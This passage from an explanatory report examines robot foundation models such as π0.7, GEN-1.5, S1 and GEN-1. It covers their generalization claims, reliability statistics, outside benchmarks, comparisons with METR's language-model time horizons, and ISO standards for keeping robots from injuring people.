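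In another test, the researchers trained one version of π0.7 without the fifth of the data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random fifth. Both versions trained on the same amount of data, but the one without the most varied tasks did much worse on short new tasks. π0.7's ability to do new tasks therefore depends heavily on how many different tasks it has trained on.

### Moving a skill to another robot

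LocoFormer could walk with robot bodies it had never trained on, but using hands on a new body is harder because the best way to grip something may change. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on several transfers of hand skills to new bodies. The easiest was setting a table. The data for that task came from several types of robot, and the older models also did well. Transfer was harder when the data for a task came only from the big UR5e industrial arms and the test robot was smaller. π0.5 did very poorly in that case, while π0.6 and π0.7 still did well.

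π0.7's advantage was clearest when the researchers went the other way, from small arms to large ones. In one task, people had used a small two-armed robot to put shirts in a paper bag, holding the bag open with one arm. A single UR5e arm can't do that, but it is tall enough to lower the shirts in from above, and π0.7 used this approach.

Shirt folding was the hardest transfer. Nobody had recorded the pair of UR5e arms folding laundry. When given generated pictures of each subgoal, π0.7 folded a flat T-shirt in 80% of attempts and earned 85.6% of the available points. It gripped the cloth from straight above, while people operating the smaller robot often tilted the gripper.

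For comparison, the researchers asked ten of their most experienced teleoperators to do the same task. The operators had an average of 375 hours of experience and had never folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. Each made three attempts without a warm-up. They succeeded 80.6% of the time and earned 90.9% of the points. (Thirty attempts can't give exactly 80.6%, so one of these numbers must be slightly off.)

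This baseline is demanding for a robot, but it measures how well people remotely control an awkward machine on their first attempts. They would probably have improved after an hour of practice, and they could fold a shirt far more reliably with their own hands.

π0.7's training data also included other tasks on the UR5e pair, such as putting a pouch in a backpack. Only the combination of this robot with this task was new, so the result doesn't show that π0.7 could control an entirely unfamiliar robot. This kind of transfer could still save companies a lot of work, because they could record demonstrations on light, cheap arms and use the skill on heavy ones that are hard to teleoperate.

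### The air-fryer dispute

In the best-known example of π0.7 combining skills, it loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer with step-by-step coaching. Without coaching, it made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. According to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, the success rate in an early air-fryer experiment rose from 5% to 95% after about half an hour of work on the wording of the instructions.

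In the coached attempts, the person did the planning and the robot carried out each step on an appliance it had little training on. That takes real ability, but less than working out how to use an air fryer by itself. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told the same outlet that you can't just ask the robot to make toast, though it tends to work well if you explain which parts to open and push.

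The dispute is about how new the task was. Ai and colleagues searched the training data and found two of their own recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, and footage from the public DROID dataset. They describe these as "quite different" from what π0.7 did. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* notes that the DROID footage shows an arm opening an air-fryer drawer and placing a bottle inside. Apart from the object, this is very close to the sweet-potato task. The Decoder compares it to data contamination in language models, where a model scores well on a test because similar questions were in its training text.

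The researchers accept part of this objection. The dataset is so large that they can't be certain which tasks are unseen, and the robot may be "remixing" skills from other situations. But they say remixing is what they mean by compositional generalization, and that it makes little practical difference whether a behaviour is truly new or a new mix of learned skills.

The Decoder seems right that the air fryer is weak evidence of a new skill. But π0.7 can't simply have replayed the DROID footage, because it shows a different robot, whose joint movements wouldn't work on π0.7's mobile robot. The model had to apply what the footage showed with the drawer and the bottle to different arms and a potato, which is still useful generalization.

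The difference probably matters in practice, because if a robot can do a new task only when something similar is in its data, a buyer needs to know what the data contains. Lucy Shi, one of the researchers, told BusinessGhana that it is very hard to tell where the model's knowledge comes from or where it will fail. Researchers could check by removing every air-fryer recording, retraining the model and repeating the test, but retraining a model of this size for one appliance would be expensive.

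The researchers say that success rates across their experiments are often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot.

### GEN-1.5 and the unplanned ability

Some tasks are hard to explain to a robot in words. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, gives the example of putting away groceries, where an instruction rarely covers where the milk goes or which way the labels should face. A demonstration can show all of these details at once, so it is well suited to in-context learning.

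Generalist's GEN-1.5 has a 30-second memory that holds video, other sensor readings and movements. To teach it a task, a person records themselves doing the task once with a pair of hand-held grippers, which takes 3 to 12 seconds, and puts the recording in the memory. The rest of the memory holds what the robot is seeing and doing now. The robot then attempts the task immediately. On ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, it succeeded in 59% of attempts on average.

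A small amount of training raised this to 83%. Generalist used five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations, and updated the model's weights ten times, whereas fine-tuning a robot model usually takes tens of thousands of updates. Generalist describes the process as reminding the model of something "it nearly knows". The ten updates changed the weights by less than 0.15%, which suggests that the model had already learned most of what it needed.

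Generalist calls GEN-1.5's ability to learn from one demonstration unplanned because nothing in the training was meant to produce it. The model trained on continuous stretches of recorded work, without examples of a demonstration followed by an attempt, so it had never encountered the jump from a finished demonstration to a new scene. Generalist also didn't use meta-learning, a method that trains a model specifically to adapt from a few examples.

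The company isn't sure why it works. One of its hypotheses is that the model learns to expect repetition because physical work is repetitive. If someone in a recording closes one box after another, a model that has just seen a box being closed can predict the next movements better by expecting the same thing again. A demonstration in the model's memory may have the same effect. If the last few seconds show a jar being opened and the camera now shows a closed jar, the model is likely to predict the movements for opening it.

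GEN-1.5 can also do more than repeat the movements it was shown. Given one demonstration of unzipping a pouch and another of taking money out of it, the robot did both in a row and worked out the movements in between. It could follow demonstrations recorded in a simulator, although its pretraining contained no simulated data. In some cases, it could copy a person who did the task with bare hands in front of its cameras.

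Generalist fine-tuned a version of its model on five minutes of people brushing a block into a bowl, then replaced the brush with a dustpan. The robot lifted the block with the dustpan and tipped it into the bowl. The company searched the text descriptions of 1.9 million pretraining scenes and found nothing very similar. Using the dustpan this way might count as a new skill, but text descriptions often leave things out, so the search could have missed a similar scene.

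Generalist says skills learned from one demonstration are more brittle than fine-tuned ones. Xataka's *Hasta ahora había que entrenar a un robot para cada tarea nueva* reports that Wired saw the robots at work and also found them inconsistent.

### S1 and the test of video against words

Skild AI took the opposite approach and trained S1 specifically to follow demonstrations. In pretraining, a demonstration is the only thing that tells the model which task to do. In the notation for policies, S1 learns

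$$\pi(\text{actions} \mid \text{observation},\ \text{demonstration})$$

where most vision-language-action models have an instruction in place of the demonstration. The demonstration may show another room, camera angle or body, so copying the positions of the hands wouldn't work. The model has to learn what the demonstrator was trying to do and how far the task has progressed.

S1 can follow much longer demonstrations than GEN-1.5. Skild AI shows it potting a plant, cooking pancakes, making pour-over coffee and assembling a kit, in attempts lasting up to ten minutes. None of these tasks was in the training data. The robot started potting the plant 11 minutes after a person began recording the demonstration video. In another test, the video showed a watering can, but the robot had only a cup of water, so it used the cup.

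To measure the benefit of video, Skild trained pairs of models on 1,000 to 100,000 hours of data. One model in each pair received a video of the task and the other received a language instruction. The two models otherwise had the same data, computing power and design.

| Tasks | Pretraining data | Success with one video | Success with language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 1,000 hours | 43% | 53% |
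| Not seen in training | 100,000 hours | 66% | 9% |

With little data, language instructions worked better than video demonstrations on familiar tasks, perhaps because a model can overfit to the many irrelevant details in a video. Video overtook language as the data grew, and its advantage became very large on new tasks. This is good evidence that a demonstration gives the model information it can't get from a short instruction.

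However, these are success rates for individual steps, averaged over the tasks. When the robot failed a step, a person fixed the problem so that testers could score the next step. A robot with an independent 66% chance of completing each step would finish a ten-step task without help only 1.6% of the time. S1 often tries again after a mistake, so its real chances should be better. Skild's videos show S1 finishing long tasks by itself, but the company hasn't said how often it does so.

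The 9% may also understate how well language can work, because an instruction such as "pot the plant" leaves out almost everything that a ten-minute video shows. A fairer comparison would be with a person coaching the robot through each step. With methods like that, π0.7 achieved 60% to 80% on new tasks, although its tasks and scoring were different.

Skild also estimates that one video is worth about 380 demonstrations. It fine-tuned the language model on between 1 and 2,000 teleoperated demonstrations of the new tasks, then interpolated between the measured success rates to estimate how many demonstrations the model would need to match S1's 66%. With 2,000 demonstrations, the fine-tuned model reached 86%, so a company that needs a reliable robot for one job would still benefit from collecting the data. The 380 figure also depends on the starting model. GEN-1.5 reached 83% with only about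 50 demonstrations, though on much shorter tasks.

In a separate test, Skild changed the scene of a familiar task by moving the objects, replacing them, or placing them so that the robot had to do half of the actions with its other arm. In the hardest version, the language model's success rate fell up to three times as much as S1's. But S1 did much worse when the video showed the opposite arm from the one the robot needed, so it still relies partly on how the demonstrator does the task.

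Flipping a pancake is probably S1's best example of a new skill. Skild's chief executive, Deepak Pathak, said the company searched all of its data for examples of flipping and found none (Wessling, 2026, *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*). As with the air fryer, it is hard to be sure that such a search finds everything. The video also showed the robot how the spatula should move, though the robot still had to work out how to make that movement with its own arm, without any recording of a robot doing it.

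### A published counterpart

Generalist and Skild describe their results in blog posts that leave out most of the technical details. *RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, Stanford University and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a similar method and includes the training procedure and the number of attempts in each test.

A long demonstration is difficult to use because the model has to keep minutes of video available while still reacting quickly. RoboTTT stores its memory in the weights of small networks inside the policy. At each time step $t$, the policy turns what it has just sensed and done into two vectors, a key $K_t$ and a value $V_t$. It then adjusts a small network $f$ so that the key produces the value:

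$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla_W \lVert f_{W_{t-1}}(K_t) - V_t\rVert^2,$$

where $W$ are the small network's weights and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. To recall something, the policy feeds a third vector, the query, into the same network. The network never grows, so using the memory takes no longer after five minutes than after five seconds. Strictly speaking, some weights do change while the robot works. But they return to the same starting values before each attempt, so they function as a memory and the robot learns nothing permanently.

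The researchers tested RoboTTT on building small circuits from parts that snap together. There were 80 possible circuits, and the robot trained on 20 of them. For each of these 20, the training data also included 5 to 20 videos of a person building the circuit by hand. In the test, the robot watched one video of a circuit it hadn't trained on. The text instruction was always "assemble circuit", so only the video showed which one to build. RoboTTT built the right circuit in 6 of 10 attempts. A version with a different kind of memory never succeeded, because it picked up the wrong parts or used them in the wrong order.

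The robot had already practised inserting such parts, so this is a new combination of known skills. The result is narrower than Skild's but clearer, because an attempt counted only if the robot finished the whole circuit.

Lengthening RoboTTT's memory during pretraining from about half a minute to over four minutes also raised its average score on three assembly tasks from 43.9% to 71.5%. RoboTTT had trained on these tasks, so longer memory seems to help with more than copying a demonstration.

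The robot can also use its own mistakes as examples. In one experiment, people corrected the robot when it went wrong. The researchers kept its failed actions in its memory but trained it to imitate only the corrections. This raised RoboTTT's score on building a toy car by 36%. Training on the corrections without the failures in memory improved the two models with long memories by an average of 13%.

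### How far the comparison with GPT-3 holds

Generalist and Skild compare their results with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model that could do many language tasks after seeing a few examples in its input. Generalist says GPT-3 averaged about 45% across a broad set of tasks with one example and up to 65% with around 100.

The closest similarity to GPT-3 is that one pretrained model can attempt many new tasks without any change to its weights. GEN-1.5 also resembles GPT-3 in that nobody trained it specifically to learn from examples. S1 was trained specifically to do this, but examples became more useful to it as the amount of pretraining grew, which is another similarity. 华尔街见闻's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* reports that Ted Xiao, who worked on Gemini Robotics at Google DeepMind, said GEN-1.5 reminded him of using GPT-3 for the first time.

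The percentages can't be compared, though. GPT-3's tests covered many kinds of language task and came mostly from other researchers, whereas Generalist chose its own ten tasks, all of which take seconds. The gains from extra examples aren't comparable either, because GPT-3 received the examples in its input, while GEN-1.5 reached 83% by updating its weights. GEN-1.5's 30-second memory holds only a few demonstrations, so nobody knows how well it would do with 100 of them in context.

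Checking whether a test task is new is also harder for robots than for language models. OpenAI could search GPT-3's training text for passages that also appeared in its tests. Movements can't be searched in a similar way, because recordings of the same action can look completely different, and actions that look alike can require different forces.

People also use the comparison for different milestones. In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Lee (2026) places robotics' "GPT-3 moment" in July 2023, when RT-2 showed that a large pretrained model could control a robot. Pathak thinks that S1 is a step in the right direction, but that robotics hasn't reached its ChatGPT moment, because the technology isn't ready for people's homes. Both can be right, because ChatGPT came out more than two years after GPT-3.

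Outsiders could try GPT-3 on their own questions soon after its release. A similar test of these robots would need tasks that the company hadn't chosen or seen before it finished training the model. The testers would have to count every attempt, score whole tasks, and let nobody step in to fix mistakes. They would also have to compare the demonstration with detailed coaching in words, and the company would have to let them search its training data for similar recordings.

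A university laboratory could use Physical Intelligence's API to fine-tune a model on several tasks, leave out another task and then see whether the robot can do it. This would test new combinations on the laboratory's own robot, but the laboratory still couldn't tell what was in the original pretraining data.

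## How reliable the robots are

A robot that completes each step of a task 99% of the time may still be too unreliable for a job with many steps. If a task has $n$ steps and the robot completes each one with probability $p$, independently of the others, it finishes the whole task with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, it finishes a 50-step task with probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 60% of the time. To finish the task 95% of the time, it would have to complete each step about 99.9% of the time.

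In repetitive work, the success rate determines how often the robot stops. Suppose it packs one item every 30 seconds:

| Success rate per item | Average time between failures | Failures in an eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 minutes | 48 |
| 99% | 50 minutes | About 10 |
| 99.9% | 8 hours 20 minutes | About 1 |
| 99.99% | 83 hours | About 1 in ten shifts |

Whether ten failures a shift are acceptable depends on how much delay or damage each one causes. If a person can fix each failure in two minutes, the robot loses about 4% of its working time, and in theory one person could look after about 25 robots. Ambi's parcel sorters drop a package a few times an hour, and customers still pay for them. A robot whose failures break glasses or stop an assembly line needs to fail much less often.

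A robot's failures often aren't independent. A robot with a 99% success rate might handle 99 kinds of shirt perfectly and fail every time on the hundredth. A laundry could then give the hundredth kind to a person. If the same number of failures were spread randomly across all the shirts, someone would have to check every one.

### GEN-1 and the rule of three

Generalist announced its model GEN-1 on 2 April 2026, according to The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026). GEN-1's success rates are among the highest any company has published for a general-purpose robot model, and it needed only about an hour of robot data per task.

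| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

Generalist's averages match these three tasks exactly, so they probably don't cover any others. Generalist also added reinforcement learning, human guidance and new ways of running the model on the robot, so the rise from 64% to 99% didn't come from pretraining alone. GEN-1 folds a box in 12.1 seconds, while GEN-0 and π0 took about 34 seconds on identical boxes. Generalist says that some tasks it has tried don't reach 99%, and that some jobs need more than 99%.

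The company didn't publish the number of attempts behind these percentages, but it did report how many times in a row the robots worked without anyone stepping in. A simple rule converts such a run into a limit on the failure rate. If a robot fails with probability $q$ on each attempt, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

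If a robot handles 200 boxes in a row without a failure, statisticians can estimate the upper limit of its failure rate with the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of boxes. Here the limit is $3/200$, or about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. A robot with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a run. The true rate could still be anywhere below the limit, such as 1.4% or 0.01%.

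| Task | Successes in a row | Failure rates ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | Above 3.5% |
| Packing phones | Over 100 | Above 3% |
| Folding boxes, servicing vacuums | Over 200 | Above 1.5% |
| Packing blocks | Over 1,800 | Above 0.17% |

It takes about 300 successes in a row to show a success rate above 99%, so only the block run is enough by itself. Showing a rate above 99.9% would take about 3,000.

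The rule also assumes that nobody picked the run because it went well. A robot that fails 1.5% of the time needs about 1,300 attempts on average to produce 200 successes in a row, so a company that records enough attempts will eventually get such a run. Generalist hasn't said how it chose its runs. It also counted repetitions without intervention, so some of the 86 T-shirts may have been badly folded.

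### Why robot results are hard to compare

π\*0.6 succeeded about 90% of the time with cardboard boxes and GEN-1 99% of the time, but this doesn't show which model is better. π\*0.6 also had to label its boxes. Each company designs its own tasks, and outsiders usually can't repeat them with the same robot and objects.

Many published results also rest on ten or twenty attempts each. If a robot succeeds in 8 out of 10, its true success rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%, at 95% confidence. The amount of human help varies between results. For instance, people coached π0.7 through new tasks and fixed S1's failed steps.

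Video is even less informative. Skild AI's *The Hidden Pillar of Robotics* points out that a company can keep filming until the robot succeeds, so a successful clip looks the same whether the robot works 5% or 99% of the time. For example, Physical Intelligence's model completed most of Holson's household challenges but succeeded in only about half of its attempts. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a review of what robots can do, notes that in the company's demonstrations with a key, the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole. This suggests that it had trained on those locks.

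Even two laboratories testing the same model can get different results because their software differs. *XPolicyLab* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists details that people often reset without noticing, such as the names of the cameras, the order of the colour channels and the scale of the gripper's position. If the software swaps red and blue, the model may do badly for reasons unrelated to its design. XPolicyLab gives 42 robot policies a common interface to avoid this. In a study with six engineers, it cut the time to connect π0.5 to a new test from over five hours to about two, or to half an hour with a coding agent.

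### What outside tests have found

The most widely reported robot benchmark is LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks on which OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.1%. Several newer models score about 98%, some without any robot pretraining, so LIBERO no longer measures what pretraining adds. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that scores above 90% mostly reflect memorisation. If the objects are always in nearly the same places, a policy can succeed by repeating the movements it learned for those places.

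*LIBERO-PRO* tests reliability by changing the scenes in existing tasks. Kadam and Parsa report that OpenVLA and π0, which both score above 90% on the original tasks, fell to 0% when objects were moved slightly. π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks. In a similar benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, a new camera angle or starting pose cut success from about 95% to under 30%, and the instruction had little effect on what many models did.

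The leaderboards in *XPolicyLab* show the same problem in RoboTwin, a set of 50 simulated two-armed tasks with a randomised version that varies conditions such as lighting, clutter and table height. Fast-WAM, which learns from video prediction but skips it on the robot, ranks first in the ordinary version with a 77.8% success rate, but succeeds only 1.9% of the time in the randomised one. π0.5 falls from 70.7% to 46.0%, so a buyer who relied on the ordinary scores alone would choose the wrong model for almost any real workplace.

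RoboDojo, another benchmark that uses XPolicyLab, also tests policies on real robots. It has 18 physical tasks on three types of two-armed robot, and each policy gets ten attempts per task. In August 2026 the best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8% of its 180 attempts. The second-best succeeded in 7.2%, and the tenth-best never succeeded. In RoboDojo's simulated tasks, π0.5 came fifth with 6.9%, and the top policy had 14.9%. Simulation therefore gives only a rough idea of which policy will work best on a real robot.

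GEN-1's 99% and RoboDojo's 12.8% can both be fair descriptions of the technology because they come from very different tests. Generalist chose a few short tasks and tuned its model for each one, while RoboDojo is meant to test many abilities, including precision, memory and long tasks. GEN-1, π0.7 and S1 aren't in RoboDojo's published top ten, so the best company models would probably do better than 12.8%, but nobody will know how much better until their makers enter them.

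*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) aimed to broaden real-world tests by letting evaluators choose their own scenes and instructions. The evaluators, at seven universities, all used the same type of robot arm. For each comparison, a server picked two of seven policies at random. The evaluator ran both from nearly the same starting position without knowing which was which, then scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100, said which was better and explained why.

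To turn such choices into a ranking, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy a strength $\theta$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}.$$

If policy A's strength is 1 higher than policy B's, A should win 73% of the time. But a comparison gives little information if the task was so hard that both policies failed, so Atreya and colleagues also estimate each task's difficulty and which policies are unusually good or bad at certain kinds of task.

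RoboArena collected 612 comparisons. To check the ranking, it also ran every policy on every task, 4,284 attempts in total. RoboArena's ranking was closer to this full result than the ranking from a conventional test in one place was. Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence co-wrote the paper, so the project isn't entirely independent of the companies, but hiding the policies' names makes it hard for evaluators to favour one. The larger limitation is that a ranking doesn't show whether even the best policy is good enough to use.

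### Robots at work

According to Epoch AI, mobile robots are already used commercially, for example to deliver food, while most tasks that involve handling objects are still in the laboratory. The main exception is warehouse picking. Roboticists told Epoch AI that warehouse picking systems work over 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks items almost as fast as a person and calls for help when it can't handle one. But it works in an area without people, and its designers could build the surroundings to suit it.

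Robots are usually three to ten times slower than people. In an uncut one-hour video, a Figure humanoid sorted packages with about 95% accuracy but took roughly four times as long as an average worker. Epoch AI doesn't think speed is the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. But at a quarter of human speed, it does only five hours of human work in that time. To match a person's eight-hour shift, it can be at most 2.5 times slower.

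Long hours also don't help on an assembly line, where the slowest station sets the pace for the others. Skild AI gives the example of a ten-station line with robots at five stations, and says a robot with 99.9% accuracy is useless there if it is ten times too slow. Reliability is also harder to achieve on a line. If each of the five robots succeeded in 98.9% of its cycles, each cycle took 30 seconds, and any failure stopped the line, the line would stop about every nine minutes.

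The 98.9% comes from Skild's own factory work. *Skild AI plans real-world deployment of its S1 general-purpose robot brain* (Crow, 2026) quotes Gupta on the results at NVIDIA's Houston factory. The company's earlier model reached 95% accuracy there after three days of data collection, while S1 needed three hours of data and now reaches 98.9%. That is a large reduction in failures and data collection time, but Skild hasn't published the number of attempts or what counted as accurate. Crow reports that S1 should be ready to install in 2027.

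Skild needed one week to get its robot to cook an egg, then two months to make it do so reliably with different eggs and in different set-ups. Skild makes its money from deployments, so it has a reason to play down other companies' demonstrations, but the account seems believable because it also reflects badly on Skild's own early results.

Less is known about how reliable humanoids are. Figure's previous robot, Figure 02, spent over 1,250 hours placing sheet metal for welding during an eleven-month trial at BMW, and Agility Robotics' Digit has reportedly moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia, according to Entrepreneur en Español's *Los robots humanoides están por llegar al trabajo*. The BMW trial averaged about 26 hours a week. These totals show that the robots did real work, but not how often they failed or needed help. Ulrich Wieland, who runs logistics at the BMW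 plant, said in June 2026 that Figure's robots were still slower than people but improving fast, according to Vanguardia's *Robots humanoides*.

An October 2026 article in MIT Technology Review was more sceptical. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the article said today's most advanced robots can do complex tasks they have seen before but are very likely to fail at anything else. The article also quoted the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who said in January that none of the companies making humanoids knew how to make them smart enough to be useful.

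LeCun's statement is too strong if moving containers counts as useful. The article's description of failure on new tasks also seems too strong, since π0.7 succeeded in 60% to 80% of attempts at new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. But an employer would consider a robot that fails one time in four a failure, so in practice the sceptics have a point.

There are few independent figures for uptime or for how often robots need remote help. Companies mostly report totals or improvements. Physical Intelligence, for example, said that Weave's remote workers had to step in half as often, but without the original rate, that could mean once an hour or once a day. Most published tests last only minutes or hours, too short to show wear. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* notes that doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years, especially in a dusty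 factory or a greasy kitchen.

### Ten-minute chores and 27-hour software tasks

The longest attempts Skild has shown with S1 take about ten minutes. Language models seem able to handle much longer tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models could complete software tasks of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

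But METR's 27 hours is how long the task takes a skilled person, whereas S1's ten minutes is how long the robot took. If the robot is three to ten times slower than a person, a person would need only one to three minutes for the same task. In this respect, comparing the two numbers directly makes robots look better than they are.

METR's figure also has a success rate attached. Researchers give a model many tasks of different lengths and fit a curve to the results. In the simplest version, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

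$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is $h$, the length at which the model succeeds half of the time. If $\beta$ were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 90% of the time on three-hour tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. A long horizon is therefore compatible with a failure rate that no factory would accept. Nobody can calculate a horizon for S1, because Skild hasn't said how often it finishes its long tasks.

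GEN-1 packed blocks 1,800 times in a row, but a long run like this isn't a time horizon, because each block was a new short task. A 27-hour software task, by contrast, is one project in which later work depends on earlier decisions.

The software tasks are easier in some ways. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences between METR's original tasks and real work, several of which METR acknowledged. A program could score every task, few mistakes had lasting consequences, and the models rarely had to use a limited resource carefully. A robot cooking an egg has only that egg, and it can't run the attempt again from a saved copy. METR's newer tests include some tasks that require judgement, and the models do worse on those. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models designed new AI evaluations for METR's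 staff, who found none of them useful.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take 2. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may not be true of robots, which could have many more chances to drop something in 30 minutes of housework than in 3. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that plausible errors in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would hardly change the doubling time.

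A comparable test for robots would time people on physical tasks lasting from seconds to hours, then have robots attempt the same tasks in unfamiliar places without help. On current evidence, the task length at which robots succeed half the time would probably be a few minutes at most. That length could be growing quickly. Digi24's *„Vor avea un impact economic uluitor”*, citing The Economist, reports that by some statistics language models connected to robots double their physical abilities every two months. But it doesn't name the measure, so that growth can't be compared with METR's.

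## Preventing injury from robot movement

Most robot failures leave nothing worse than a badly folded shirt or a stopped assembly line. But a robot can also hurt someone, even while it is doing its task correctly. If its task is to carry a laundry basket across a room, it succeeds when the basket arrives, whether or not it knocked over a child on the way. A robot can cause injuries in several ways:

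- Impact: a moving arm, or something it is carrying, hits a person.
- Crushing: the robot traps a hand against a table, a wall or one of its own joints.
- Falling: a walking robot topples onto someone.
- Objects: the robot drops a heavy pan, spills hot water or swings a knife.
- Fire: a damaged or faulty lithium-ion battery overheats and burns.

Factories protect workers from being hit or crushed mainly by keeping them away from moving robots. In 1979, the arm of an automated transfer vehicle killed Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford plant in Michigan who had climbed into the storage racks to fetch parts by hand. He was the first person known to have been killed by a robot. Fences with gates that stop the machine when opened prevent many such accidents, but a robot that tidies a family's kitchen can't be fenced off from people.

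### Why a learned policy is hard to certify

Engineers can check a programmed arm's path in advance, but a learned policy's movements depend on its camera images, and engineers can't check every possible image. A policy's good behaviour in one scene is also weak evidence that it will behave well in a similar one. In *LIBERO-PRO*, slightly moving the objects made previously successful policies fail, although the test measured task failure rather than danger.

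Testing alone would take far too long to show that a robot is safe. Safety engineers grade a robot's protective functions by how rarely they fail in a dangerous way. The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, the new edition usually requires performance level b for robots too weak to be a significant hazard and a higher level for all others. The higher level is usually d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

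By the rule of three, testing a policy to show this would take three million hours without a dangerous movement, or about 340 years for one robot working non-stop. A thousand robots could do it in about four months. But the result would apply only to that version of the policy in the mix of surroundings it was tested in, and companies retrain their models often.

### Limiting the robot from outside the policy

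Engineers usually leave the policy uncertified and put a separate safety layer between it and the motors. This layer monitors speed, force and distance, and can slow or stop the robot whatever the policy outputs. It can meet a strict standard because it is simple enough for engineers to list its parts, look up how often each one fails, and duplicate the important ones. The protective stop that was triggered during the tests of real-time chunking is one example.

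Language-model developers also put checks outside the model, such as filters on its answers and limits on which files an agent can open. A filter can hold back a whole answer while checking it, but a robot's safety layer has only a fraction of a second to react. Stopping the robot can also be dangerous, for example if it is holding a pot of boiling water.

IBF Solutions lists three approaches to protecting people who share a space with robots: a person guides the robot by hand, the robot keeps its distance, or the robot limits how hard it can hit. These come from a 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066, whose content is now part of ISO 10218-2. *More safety for humans and machines*, an interview published by the sensor maker SICK, describes the specification's limits on collision force and pressure as a key element of the new edition.

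#### Keeping a safe distance

A robot that keeps its distance has to start braking early enough to stop before a person reaches it. In simplified form, the specification's minimum distance is

$$S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C,$$

where $v_h$ is the person's speed, $v_r$ is the robot's speed towards the person, $T_r$ is the time the safety system takes to react, $T_s$ is the time the robot then takes to stop, $B$ is its braking distance, and $C$ is an allowance for sensor errors and for how far someone can reach in before the sensors detect them.

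The specification assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second if the system can't measure the person's actual speed. Suppose the arm moves at 1 metre a second, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm then takes 0.3 seconds and 15 centimetres to stop. With an allowance of 20 centimetres, the distance is

$$S = 1.6 \times 0.4 + 1 \times 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.09\ \text{metres}.$$

The person's movement accounts for more than half of this. Reaction time also matters a lot. If the stop command came from a model in the cloud with an extra delay of 250 milliseconds, about the total delay of Google's first Gemini Robotics model, the robot and the person would move another 65 centimetres closer together before braking began. The safety layer therefore has to run on or next to the robot.

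#### Limiting the force of a collision

A robot that hands someone a cup can't stay a metre away, so it has to move slowly enough that a collision doesn't injure them. The specification treats the body as a spring with stiffness $k$. In the worst case, all the energy of the collision goes into compressing the spring. If $F$ is the highest permitted force and $v$ is the speed at contact, then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k} \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{k\mu}}.$$

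Here $\mu$ is the effective mass of the robot and the body part together, given by $1/\mu = 1/m_{\text{person}} + 1/m_{\text{robot}}$. The term $m_{\text{robot}}$ is half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus the mass of its load. For an arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram load, $m_{\text{robot}}$ is 12 kilograms.

ISO/TS 15066 gives the chest a mass of 40 kilograms, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a limit of 280 newtons for a brief impact. The effective mass is then 9.2 kilograms, and the arm may move at up to $280/\sqrt{25{,}000 \times 9.2}$, or 0.58 metres a second. The table compares this speed limit with the one for a hand, for which the specification gives a mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre.

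| Contact | Force limit | Effective mass | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to move | 280 N | 9.2 kg | 0.58 m/s |
| Hand, free to move | 280 N | 0.57 kg | 1.35 m/s |
| Hand, trapped against a table | 140 N | 12 kg | 0.15 m/s |

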